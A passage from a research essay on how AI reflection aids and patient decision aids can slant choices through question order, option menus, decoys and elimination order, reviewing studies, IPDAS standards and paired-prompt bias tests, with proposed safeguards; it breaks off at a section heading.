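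| 5 | How would you feel if someone else took the job? | How would you feel if he moved and was unhappy? |
| 6 | What do you want to do about the offer? | What do you want to do about the offer? |

Sequence A starts by asking about the job-seeker's hopes, and most people's working lives fall short of their hopes. The second question points to the present job as the reason. The third and fourth present the partner as someone who would gain from the money and the new city, and the fifth treats refusal as losing the job to a rival. By the last question, the job-seeker has written down several reasons to go and has had little cause to mention that their partner wants to stay.

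Sequence B opens with something the couple already has, so moving looks like a loss from the start. The third question repeats the partner's objection in his own words. The fourth has the couple picture themselves alone in a strange city. The fifth makes the job-seeker responsible for the partner's unhappiness, and none of the five asks about work.

A thoughtful friend might ask any of these questions. Because the user supplies all the answers, their conclusion will feel like their own. The same could be true for people talking with the coach that Teng and colleagues told to steer only by asking questions. Nobody has tested these two sequences. A user with a settled preference should reach the same conclusion after either one, but Zaller and Feldman's account predicts that a torn user's conclusion will often depend on which sequence they get.

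Asking all ten questions would be fairer, but one set still has to come first. A designer could randomise the order, as pollsters often do, so that it doesn't bias everyone's answers in the same direction. That is enough for a poll, which reports an average, but it doesn't help the individual user, who still sees the questions in one order and makes one decision.

### Questions that depend on the last answer

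A reader who distrusts a poll can check its questions. Ipsos notes that British Polling Council rules require companies to publish all relevant questions in the order they asked them. The designer of an AI can't publish such a list, because the AI writes each question in response to the last answer. Even an AI that chose among only three follow-ups each time could produce 59,049 sequences in ten turns. A designer can publish the AI's instructions, but a model may not follow them, as the baseline chatbot in the Reflecti-Mate experiment showed.

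An aid that adapts to the user can make a slant worse or better. If the job-seeker mentions promotion first, an aid that follows up on whatever the user says will ask about promotion, and its questions can come to resemble sequence A even though nobody wrote them that way. A job-seeker who mentions their partner first may get sequence B instead. Either transcript would look like attentive listening. But an adaptive aid can also detect after three questions that the partner hasn't come up, which a printed questionnaire can't do.

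Poll respondents also have less at stake than people reflecting on their own decisions. They answer quickly, about matters they may not have considered before and won't have to decide. Someone choosing where to live has more reason to resist a leading question, though they may also spend much longer answering an AI's questions.

### Split-ballot tests of conversations

Designers can still run split-ballot tests if they randomise the rule that generates the questions. They might instruct the aid to start with work for half the users and with the relationship for the other half, then let the conversations run freely. At the end, everyone answers the same fixed questions about their choice and priorities. The difference between the groups' answers measures the effect of the opening topic, including any effect it had through the aid's later questions.

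A designer needs about 400 users for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in what people choose, and about 1,600 for a five-point difference. These numbers are large for a university laboratory but very small for a company with millions of users. Pollsters have routinely run such tests for decades. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) drew on 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys alone.

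Before the test, the designer should also ask people how torn they are. If order affects only conflicted users, an average over everyone could hide a large effect on them. Since these are real decisions, users should consent to taking part, and the designer should be willing to release each version.

Designers could run a cheaper first round of tests with a second model playing the user. These tests would show whether two versions ask different questions, but not how much the questions influence real people.

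### When the model's own verdict changes

The user's wording can also influence the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked four models who was at fault, then changed how the story was told or how they asked for the verdict.

Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is about the rate expected by chance, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Shifting the point of view, for instance by calling the narrator "the main person", changed 24.3%. In one story, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine. Most of the four models first found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with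 "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of them blamed him.

The format of the request mattered as much or more. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. When the models responded without instructions, 55% of their responses differed from the original verdict. The share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, as the models offered more reassurance and practical advice. This comparison is less precise because another model sorted the free responses into categories, and human judges sorting a sample agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

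Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts across formats. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can alter how deliberate someone's actions seem, so some of the other changes may be reasonable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

A reflection aid has to interpret the user's situation to decide what to ask next, even if it never gives a verdict. If its view of who is being unreasonable depends on how the user tells the story, its questions may too. A job-seeker who writes "I don't think it's selfish to want this" could get questions about selfishness that they wouldn't have got by writing "Is it selfish to want this?" Aids that pass information between several models could also cause such a change by rewording what the user wrote. In CONSIDER, for instance, a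 summary that turns "I" into "the user" might be enough to alter the opponent. Designers can test for this without recruiting participants by giving an aid the same dilemma in the first and third person and comparing its questions.

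## Which options count as live

Every question an aid asks about the job offer takes some set of options for granted. "Would you rather stay or go?" allows two, and leaves out commuting or looking for a better-paid job in the same city. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the available options a person actually weighs. The set is usually small. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, cite earlier research showing that people who face more than a few alternatives tend to examine only some of them.

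An option outside the set loses whatever its merits, because nobody compares it with anything. For any option *j*,

$$P(\text{choose } j) = P(\text{consider } j) \times P(\text{choose } j \mid \text{consider } j).$$

Suppose 50% of job-seekers in this position would choose to do the new job remotely if they considered it, but only 20% think of it or hear about it from the aid. Then 10% choose it. A description glowing enough to convince everyone who considered it would raise that to only 20%, whereas mentioning the option neutrally to everyone would raise it to 50%. Users can also argue with a slanted description of an option, but they have nothing to argue with if the aid leaves it out.

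### What people leave out

The same arithmetic is the best argument for letting an AI suggest things, because people overlook a great deal on their own. Bond and colleagues showed this for objectives, meaning the things a person wants from a decision. Overlooking an objective can also lead people to overlook options, since someone who forgets that they want their evenings free has no reason to look for a job that would allow it.

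In each of three studies, business students listed every objective they thought relevant to a decision they knew well. They then read a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down in some form.

| Decision | People | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
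| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Some of the omitted objectives were important. When the executives ranked their objectives a week later, 35% ranked first an objective they had failed to list. The internship study is closest to what a reflection aid does, because these students were in the middle of the decision. They had a week to think, were told to return to the question several times, and got a reminder halfway through, but they still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a 9-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average, against 7.4 for the ones they had thought of.

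A master list may create some of the objectives it seems to reveal. "Allows me to meet interesting people" sounds good to almost anyone, and a student who ticks it may never have cared about it before. Bond and colleagues partly guarded against this by including a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, in the final ratings. It scored only 2.9, so people weren't rating everything highly. But that is one item, and it doesn't show that the ticked objectives would have affected anyone's choice of internship. Participants were also generous in matching their own entries to the list, which would understate how many objectives they had missed. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts. On balance the finding looks sound, and it means that an aid that works only with what the user brings will often work with half of what they care about.

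### Adding an option that nobody wants

An aid that adds options can influence a user's choice even through the options the user rejects. The best-known example is the decoy, an option that few people would pick but that makes a similar, better option more attractive. If a user is choosing between jobs A and B, for instance, an aid could make A more attractive by adding job C, which is similar to A but worse.

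| Job | Salary | Days of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| A | $80,000 | 15 |
| B | $65,000 | 30 |
| C (decoy) | $60,000 | 28 |

B dominates C because it has higher pay and more holiday. A doesn't dominate C, because C has more holiday than A. So nobody who cares only about pay and holiday should choose C, and adding it should not affect the choice between A and B. But there is now a simple argument for B, which is that it beats C on both counts. C also widens the range of salaries. The $15,000 gap between A and B used to be the whole range but is now three quarters of it, so it may look smaller.

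*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported that adding a dominated option can increase the share of people who choose the option that dominates it. Dozens of later experiments found the same, and researchers named it the attraction effect. It violates regularity, the principle that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose one already there, which many theories of choice assume. If 50 people in 100 pick B over A, then under regularity adding C can take some of them away but can't bring more in. The effect is also surprising because common sense suggests that C would draw its few supporters mostly from B, the job it resembles.

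Nearly all of those experiments described every option entirely in numbers, as the table above does. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise recognise at least one of the differences between the options. The options included films, fruit, powdered soft drinks, and hotel rooms shown with photographs of the decor. None of the 19 studies produced an attraction effect. In 14, the option the decoy was supposed to help became less popular, although most of these falls could be due to chance. When the researchers added a half-strength grape drink to a choice between grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%.

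They then kept the options the same and changed only how they presented them. People chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. Adding a decoy, a 23% chance of $507, doubled the share choosing the riskier bet from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the chances instead of percentages, the decoy made almost no difference (24% without it and 26% with it). In a second set of bets, the decoy raised the share from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels. Even without a decoy, replacing the numbers with a picture raised the riskier bet's share by at least 10 percentage points in both experiments, so a designer who uses pictures to remove decoy effects may influence choices in another way.

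In the same year, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reported 91 more attempts to produce the effect, across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 of those attempts produced a reliable effect. Both pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced it.

Defenders of the effect replied that these tests were run under the wrong conditions. Its discoverers said that a decoy works only if people lack a strong preference between the main options, can see that one option dominates the decoy, and don't find the decoy especially repellent or appealing. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argued that other influences on a choice often swamp a decoy, and that the effect does appear in well-designed studies and in real life, particularly where price is one of the attributes. The discoverers' reply is reasonable about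 fruit, since many people know whether they like apples better than oranges. Simonson's point about price is less convincing against Frederick and colleagues, who found no effect with hotel rooms and bottled drinks that had prices. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues tested films under the discoverers' conditions and found an effect of zero. Frederick and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the results of any of the five earlier studies they knew of that reported a decoy effect with more realistic options.

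Rath and Marupudi (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, describe a consensus that decoys work reliably with numerical options, and inconsistent results with options that people perceive directly. A designer whose aid discusses options in ordinary sentences can therefore treat decoys as a fairly minor concern. They deserve more attention when an aid builds a comparison table or asks users to score options out of ten, because the options then resemble the numerical ones that produced the effect. A decoy can appear without anyone intending it, since a model told to offer three jobs when only two are any good may fill the third row with a worse version of one of them.

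Software can easily find dominated rows in a table of numbers. It shouldn't delete them without asking, because the table may omit something that matters to the user, such as job C being ten minutes from their mother. The aid could say that B beats C on everything listed and ask whether C has some other attraction.

### How the order of elimination can decide

Even when the list of options is fixed and each is described fairly, the order in which an aid compares them can determine which one is left at the end. Suppose our job-seeker can move, stay, or commute by renting a room in the new city during the week. They care about three things about equally.

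| What matters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Move | Commute | Stay |
| The relationship | Stay | Move | Commute |
| Being able to change course later | Commute | Stay | Move |

A person choosing between moving, commuting and staying compares the options two at a time and prefers whichever is better on two of three criteria. They prefer moving to commuting, because moving is better for their career and their relationship. They also prefer commuting to staying, and staying to moving. These preferences form a cycle, so there is no overall favourite. An aid that eliminates the loser of one comparison and then compares the winner with the remaining option will still select one.

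| First comparison | Survivor | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move or commute? | Move | Move or stay? | Stay |
| Commute or stay? | Commute | Commute or move? | Move |
| Stay or move? | Stay | Stay or commute? | Commute |

Whichever option is left out of the first comparison wins. Most people would bring this decision to an aid as a choice between staying and moving. An aid that settled that choice first and then asked "have you thought about commuting?" would lead this person to commute, even though they had answered both questions sincerely.

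This can't happen to someone with a consistent ranking, because their favourite wins every comparison whenever it comes up. Psychologists disagree about how often an individual's preferences form a cycle. Cycles arise much more easily in groups. If each row of the first table described a different member of a three-person club, every member would have a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences would form a cycle.

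Levine and Plott, in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, describe how groups often narrow down many alternatives and then choose among those that remain by a procedure fixed in advance. They had a chance to try this out when their large flying club met to vote on which aircraft to keep for its members. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet, and they steered the vote by designing the agenda.

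Three hundred fleets make 44,850 pairs, too many for any meeting to compare, so an agenda has to group the options and let people reject a whole group at once. An aid does the same when it asks a broad question first. Asking "Do you want to take the job or turn it down?" groups moving with commuting, while asking "Do you want to live together all week?" groups moving with staying. A user who says yes to the second question rules out commuting without hearing anything in its favour.

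The article claims only that controlling the agenda can control the decision "within a range of circumstances", and says the limits of that range are unknown. A person thinking alone has some protections that the club lacked. They can reopen a rejected option the next morning without calling a meeting or outvoting anyone. But they may not think to reopen it, especially if the aid has stopped mentioning that option.

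An aid could itself reopen an eliminated option by comparing the final choice with the first option it eliminated. If our job-seeker has chosen to stay, this comparison will show that they prefer commuting. That would be frustrating, but they would learn that their three concerns favor different options, and could then think about which matters most.

### When a model writes the menu

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can go beyond a choice between two options. They assembled 307 dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and the rest about situations an AI system might face. They added two options to each dilemma. One was a compromise, which keeps an important aim from each side, and the other was a reframed option, which changes the conflict by bringing in a new principle, a neglected person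 or a different timescale. For the job offer, a compromise might be to accept on condition of working from home two days a week. A reframed option might start from the partner's unhappiness at work and look for a city where both could find jobs they like.

People chose one of the two new options about 61% of the time, so anyone who had offered them only the original pair would have misjudged what most of them wanted. But the two-option and four-option experiments had only 31 participants in total, aged 19 to 34, and they were judging other people's dilemmas. They also had to pick one of the four options, so some may have disliked them all.

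The options offered affected which values the choices expressed, as well as which actions people favoured. Choi and colleagues had a model label each chosen option with the values it represented. In the film dilemmas, moving from two options to four increased the share of wisdom among people by 5.8 percentage points and reduced the share of freedom by 0.8. Among the seven models they report figures for, freedom fell by between 4.4 and 7.5 points. Sensible-sounding middle options may therefore draw choices away from options that let people do as they like, and more so when a model chooses.

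The criteria named in the prompt also affected the models' choices. In the original prompt, the researchers asked models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. They then tested other versions on twelve models. With a neutral prompt, the models chose a compromise or reframed option 49% of the time on average. Stressing conflict resolution raised the average to 60%, with an increase for all twelve models. When the prompt named only ethics, the average was 52%, but the models varied widely, and several shifted from compromises towards reframed options. GPT-4o chose a compromise or reframed option 41% of the time when the prompt mentioned only ethics and 59% when it stressed conflict resolution.

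The instruction "help the user resolve the conflict" can carry a value judgment, though few designers would think of it as one. Someone who has promised their partner not to move may face a conflict that they ought to settle by keeping the promise, and an aid with this instruction would be more likely to look for a way around the promise.

Models are good at writing options. When 61 online evaluators compared options from different sources, compromises written by people won 29% of their comparisons overall, while those from each of three models won 57% or 58%. Reframed options written by people won 24%, and those from the models won between 54% and 68%. The comparison was fairly easy for the models, since the human writers were working through at least 15 dilemmas in a two-hour session. The models' advantage was also smaller on feasibility. Evaluators rated GPT-5's reframed options about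 as feasible as the human ones, and those from Qwen, an open-weight model, as less feasible. A real job-seeker would know things that neither a model nor a hired writer could, such as whether their manager has ever let anyone work from home.

There is more reason to worry about models choosing which options to keep. People picked the new options at almost the same rate whether a person (60%) or GPT-5 (62%) had written them. Across 15 models, the rate was 41% for the human-written options and 82% for GPT-5's. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may come from the dilemmas themselves, since the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas. But people answered the same dilemmas and showed almost no gap. If an aid has one model draft twenty options and another shortlist four, the second model could drop the user's own idea because of how it was written. A simple safeguard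 is never to let the model remove an option the user proposed.

### Widening the menu

Asking for the user's own options first takes little effort, and it lets the user and the designer see what the AI later added. It won't be enough by itself, given how much people forget. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested several ways of helping people list more of their objectives. The two that worked best were giving people the names of categories, and challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Both produced more objectives without reducing their quality. Giving people sample objectives helped less.

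An aid could borrow both methods before suggesting anything. It might tell the user that most people miss about half of what matters to them, and then ask about work, home, money and other people in turn. The designer chooses these four categories, but the user fills them in. The aid can then use the user's objectives to look for options. If the user writes "dinner together most nights", the aid can ask what arrangements would allow that, and the user may think of remote work without the aid proposing it. The 2010 experiments were about objectives, so they don't show whether the same prompts produce better options.

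Always showing "none of these" and "not yet" lets people reject a menu without leaving the conversation. Designers can also learn from the rejections, since a menu that a third of users reject is probably missing something. But these two choices add little to the options a person is considering, because someone who picks "none of these" still needs something to do instead. The aid should then ask what was wrong with the options and use the answer to find others.

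"Not yet" needs more care, because it appeals to anyone who finds the decision painful. If the employer wants an answer by Friday, waiting until Monday means turning the job down. An aid that offers "not yet" should show what the user would lose by waiting and suggest what they could find out in the meantime, such as whether the employer would extend the deadline.

A designer can also have the model write options from several points of view, such as the partner's, the employer's, or that of the user in ten years' time. This fits Choi and colleagues' definition of reframing, in which a neglected person's viewpoint is one of the things that can change a conflict. But somebody has to choose the viewpoints, just as somebody has to choose the theories when the menu consists of ethical theories. The same model also writes every viewpoint. Using several models may not help much, because Choi and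 colleagues classified the reframed options of six models and found that justice was the most or second most common value for each, as it was for the human writers. Each viewpoint also makes the menu longer, and people given a long menu tend to look at only part of it.

Other people could supply options that a model misses. Bond and colleagues compiled their internship list partly from the students' own answers, so an objective that one student forgot was often on the list because another had remembered it. An aid could similarly collect what couples in this position tried, with the consent of those earlier users. Common solutions would dominate such a collection, so the aid would need to show some rare ones too, such as both partners going part-time, which only one couple may have thought of.

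## What a balanced presentation requires

Once the options are listed, someone has to describe them. In medicine, people have been trying for more than twenty years to do so without favouring any option, mainly through patient decision aids. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, describes these aids in *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* as pamphlets, videos and web resources that state the decision, set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help people think about which of these matter most to them. Patients use the aids in addition to consulting a clinician.

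By 2003 there was evidence that decision aids changed what patients chose. For example, fewer people had hysterectomies or surgery for a herniated disc when they knew about non-surgical options. That looked like progress as long as the aids were unbiased, but nothing stopped a developer from producing a slanted one. As Stacey and Volk (2021) recount in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, researchers founded the collaboration in 2003 to agree on standards. Its first checklist had 74 items and was hard to apply, so the members later chose a minimum set. Washington State began using the criteria to certify decision aids in 2016, and it gives clinicians who use certified aids extra legal protection.

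### From a definition to a checklist

The collaboration's original chapter on balance, from 2005, didn't define the term. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (2013) reviewed 40 articles, found that 12 defined balance explicitly or implicitly, and merged those definitions into one. Under this definition, a balanced aid presents the relevant options and the information about them completely and without bias, in a way that lets people process the information without bias. This applies to format as well as content, so an aid that gives only survival rates or only death rates can be unbalanced.

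*Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) updated the review. It included 64 articles, and still only 13 offered a definition. The paper's own definition adds that the information should be objective, transparent, evidence-informed and "salient", and should not favour one option over another. Completeness and salience can conflict. A leaflet that lists thirty side effects is more complete than one that lists five, but patients will find it harder to spot the ones that matter, and somebody has to decide which those are.

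The current standard is version 5.0, which Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) present in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*. In two rounds of voting, 202 patients, policy makers, researchers and clinician researchers from 26 countries considered changes to the criteria. A tool must meet seven "qualifying" criteria to count as a decision aid. Ten "essential" criteria are meant to reduce the risk of biased decisions, though three apply only to screening tests. Another 54 "enhancing" criteria are desirable but not required. The table shows how version 5.0 classifies the criteria most relevant to balance, according to a policy brief by Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*.

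| What the aid does | Status in version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Lists the options, including "wait and see" if relevant | Qualifying |
| Describes the benefits and harms of the options | Qualifying |
| Shows these features "in a balanced manner" | Essential |
| States clearly where the money to develop it came from | Essential |
| Lets patients compare benefits and harms side by side | Enhancing |
| Describes how the condition develops if the patient chooses no treatment | Enhancing |
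| Gives probabilities in both positive and negative frames | Enhancing |
| Describes the uncertainty around the probabilities | Enhancing (formerly essential) |
| Describes how an evaluation showed that undecided patients found it balanced | Enhancing |

Balance is compulsory, but most of the features that would help an assessor check for it are optional. The essential criterion explains "balanced" only with the examples "neutral, unbiased, non-directive, complete", which themselves need explaining, so much depends on the assessor's judgment. An aid that gives survival rates but never mentions death rates could pass if its assessor didn't notice. There is a case for this leniency, since reliable probabilities don't exist for every condition and a side-by-side table doesn't work in an audio recording.

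Of the optional criteria, the item about choosing no treatment is the one whose optional status is most surprising. People have long disputed whether decision aids should include this choice, because offering "do nothing" seems odd when the evidence clearly favours treatment. The 2013 review suggested a sensible compromise in which patients are told what would happen without treatment, but doing nothing isn't presented as a reasonable choice. It called giving this information "ethically important". Under version 5.0, an aid that lists waiting as an option must describe its benefits and harms, but designers who decide that waiting isn't relevant can omit what would happen without treatment.

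### Meanings of balance that conflict

Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by balance. Stalmeier, Volk and colleagues (2012), in *Balancing the Presentation of Information and Options*, reviewed earlier articles and recorded what each meant by the term. Some researchers meant equal emphasis on positive and negative information, which in practice often means equal space. Others meant an even tone that avoids value judgements. Some wanted equal weight on equally important information, so that a benefit to one patient in three gets more attention than a side effect in one patient in 10,000. Others meant completeness. Many studies gave no definition and asked users whether the aid seemed balanced. Version 5.0 specifies that these users should be undecided patients, presumably because people who have already chosen may see any support for the alternative as a slant.

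A video about colon cancer screening shows how these can conflict. In *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?*, Griffith, Fichter and colleagues (2008) assigned adults aged 50 to 85 to watch one of two versions. The only difference was that one version included clips of two men, one of whom decided against screening.

If balance means completeness, the version with the clips is better, because people can decline screening and the video should discuss that. Equal space would also require giving the case for declining as much time as the case for being screened. But medical guidelines recommend screening for most people in this age range, so a designer who wants to weight each option by the evidence would think equal time gives declining too much weight. Equal tone requires the man who declines to seem as sensible as the people who accept, whatever the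 evidence. The clips also include personal stories, and viewers may be persuaded by the man himself more than by his reasons. The IPDAS members left personal stories out of their first checklist because the evidence about them conflicted.

Viewers rated the version with the clips as less in favour of screening, but only 17 of the 106 participants (16%) rated the video they saw as neither for nor against it. These ratings didn't settle whether the video was balanced, because a designer who wanted most viewers to call it neutral would have had to weaken the case for screening much further, and might have misled them about the evidence.

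Designers therefore have to decide which kind of balance comes first. There is a good case for completeness when choosing which options to include, because patients can't consider an option that the aid omits. Designers should weight the facts about each option according to the evidence. Equal space is the least useful measure, since one side's three points can be far more compelling than the other's, as Chong and Druckman's work on strong and weak frames showed.

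### What ratings of balance can show

In the 2013 review, ten studies with at least ten respondents measured balance, all by asking users. Most used a five-point scale, for instance from "clearly slanted" towards surgery to "clearly slanted" against it. The share of users who called the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% for the colon cancer video to 96% for an aid about prostate cancer treatment.

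Such ratings help detect a slant that readers can see. When women aged about 40 rated an aid on breast screening, 49% found it completely balanced and 29% thought it leaned a little against screening, which gives the designers a specific slant to check for. Ratings also depend on who is asked. In a small study of an aid for prenatal testing, 84% of the women but only 53% of their spouses found it balanced.

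Aids that showed the options or arguments side by side did best, with 70% to 96% of users calling them balanced. None of the other four aids reached 60%. This is weak evidence that the layout was responsible, because the aids dealt with different conditions and nobody had randomly assigned users to layouts. The reviewers also point out that a side-by-side display can contain unbalanced information. For example, a table can leave out a treatment without looking incomplete.

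In *Patient decision aids*, Gheondea-Eladi (2019) checked the content of 20 aids, sampled at random from an inventory based on the IPDAS criteria, by drawing each decision as a tree with a branch for every possible course of action. Twelve aids did not discuss every branch. Many offered two options when there were more, and some grouped several alternatives under "do not take". A patient who declines a drug might try another one, change their diet or wait six months, which are very different choices.

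Experiments can reveal influences that readers and content checks would miss. In a 2010 trial of a decision aid about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, Peter Ubel and colleagues varied whether women read about the risks or the benefits first. The order affected how worried they were about side effects and how impressed they were by the drug. It had no such effect on women who also read about their chances of other illnesses, such as a heart attack, over the next five years. The researchers cautioned that the effects were small and said the trial should be repeated before designers relied on this added information to prevent them.

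Tests of this kind are still uncommon. Of the 64 articles in the 2021 update, 42 measured balance in some way, but only eight investigated mechanisms that could introduce bias. Martin and colleagues recommend experiments for new components and assessments by both patients and experts. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* reports that 96% of 51 aids met the formal criterion of presenting positive and negative features in a balanced manner, while 76% disclosed their funding and 67% had an update policy. The aids may really have been balanced, but the high pass rate may also partly reflect how hard the criterion is to fail, since it is harder to notice what a leaflet has left out than whether it names its funder.

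### What decision aids achieve

Patient decision aids help people, even if the aids have flaws. Cochrane's latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. It compares the aids with usual care, which could be general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials | Certainty of evidence |
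|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | 94% more likely | 25 | High |
| An informed choice that fits the person's values | 75% more likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about personal values | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 | High |
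| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

If 30% of patients under usual care make an informed choice that fits their values, a relative increase of 75% would bring that to about 53%. Few interventions as cheap as a leaflet have so large an effect. Consultations in which clinicians used the aids took only a minute and a half longer on average.

These trials don't show that balance caused the benefits, because they didn't compare balanced aids with slanted ones. A leaflet that favoured surgery could still teach patients a great deal about surgery. The result about values is also weaker if researchers ask about values only after people have used the aid, since an aid that changed those values would appear to match them. The lack of extra regret is reassuring about harm, but patients who never learned of an alternative have no particular reason to regret missing it.

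### From a leaflet to a conversation

A committee can read a leaflet before its release and know what every patient will see. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid* met all 14 of the qualifying and essential criteria for treatment decisions after its US developers compared the nearly finished update with the version 5.0 checklist and made a few last edits. A chatbot's designer can't do the same check because there is no finished text to compare with a checklist.

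Recent tests of AI-written health information give some idea of the problem, though they used standards other than IPDAS. *Evaluating the quality and readability of AI-generated information on adenomyosis* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 on 25 common questions about a disorder of the womb. DeepSeek scored 62 and GPT-5 scored 43 on DISCERN, a questionnaire that covers, among other things, whether a text is balanced and whether it describes what would happen without treatment. The quality of both models' answers was stable over three separate cycles, but when researchers asked the same question three times in a row, DeepSeek's answers varied significantly on several measures. A patient who asks again because they didn't understand may therefore get a better or worse account of their options.

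Fixed texts written by AI do well. In *No overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026), 133 patients in Croatia read summaries of research on exercise and psychological support. Half read Cochrane's summaries and half read versions by ChatGPT-4o. There was no significant overall difference in comprehension, trust, clarity or intention to follow the advice. Patients were more confident in their decision after reading the AI's summary on psychological support than after reading Cochrane's, which may or may not be good. The trial mainly measured whether patients intended to take up the interventions, and a slanted summary could do well on that. Krenn and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI-simplified patient materials and concluded that experts must still check each text before release. Such checking is practical for a leaflet but not for millions of conversations.

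Some AI decision aids also go further than informing people. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* reports on a system that uses a young patient's preferences and clinical data to generate up to two personalised drug plans. Because the system chooses which plans to offer, it acts more as an adviser than a reflection aid. Rheumatologists, patients and an AI judge evaluated it, but a balance check would also have to cover the plans it didn't offer.

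Designers can apply the IPDAS criteria to a sample of conversations in place of a single text. The sample has to be large. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that a reviewer sees none in *n* of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If an aid omits an important option in 1% of conversations, a reviewer who reads ten has about a 90% chance of seeing no omission. Reading 300 reduces that chance to about 5%. The sample should include users who are confused, hurried or ask one-sided questions, since an aid may be balanced only with people who ask balanced questions. Alternatively, the aid could talk freely but always show the same reviewed table of options before the user decides.

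Some criteria carry over easily to our job-seeker. An aid can list staying in the present job as an option, and describe the pros and cons of each choice and the likely result of letting the offer lapse. It should disclose its funding, particularly if a recruitment company paid for it. The requirement for the best available evidence is harder to meet. There may be research on how people feel after moving for work, but no trial can show how this partner will feel in that city.

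### Paired prompts

AI companies have developed their own tests of balance, mostly for politics. In November 2025 Anthropic described how it trains Claude to treat opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" at the time, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic tests a model by sending it two versions of a request, written from opposing political sides. In an example given by eWeek, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, and the other asks for the opposite argument. Anthropic uses an AI grader to score whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives, and whether the model refuses to answer.

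Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 94%, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about as well as Claude. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its previous models in OpenAI's own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). This claim of improvement doesn't show how much bias remained. All these companies have since released newer models.

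Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, graded the responses for Anthropic's published scores. To its credit, Anthropic published the test and repeated part of it, 250 prompts, with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-5's grading apparently rewarded an even tone where Anthropic wanted equal depth. The same disagreement recurs in the medical literature, and here it affected a model's score.

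A model could also treat both sides equally by being one-sided with each. If it flatters both the user who favours the Act and the user who opposes it, its responses match, but neither user hears the other side's case. The separate score for opposing perspectives helps catch this. Neither score covers positions outside the pair. Some Americans oppose the Act because they want the government to insure everyone, and a test that pairs supporters with critics on the right could overlook them.

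Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers only American politics and single exchanges, and that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Designers could still adapt the method for reflection aids. They could simulate two job-seekers with the same facts about the job and the partner, one leaning towards going and the other towards staying. They would then compare whole conversations to check whether the aid challenged both people equally hard and told them about the same alternatives.

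### When the two sides aren't equal

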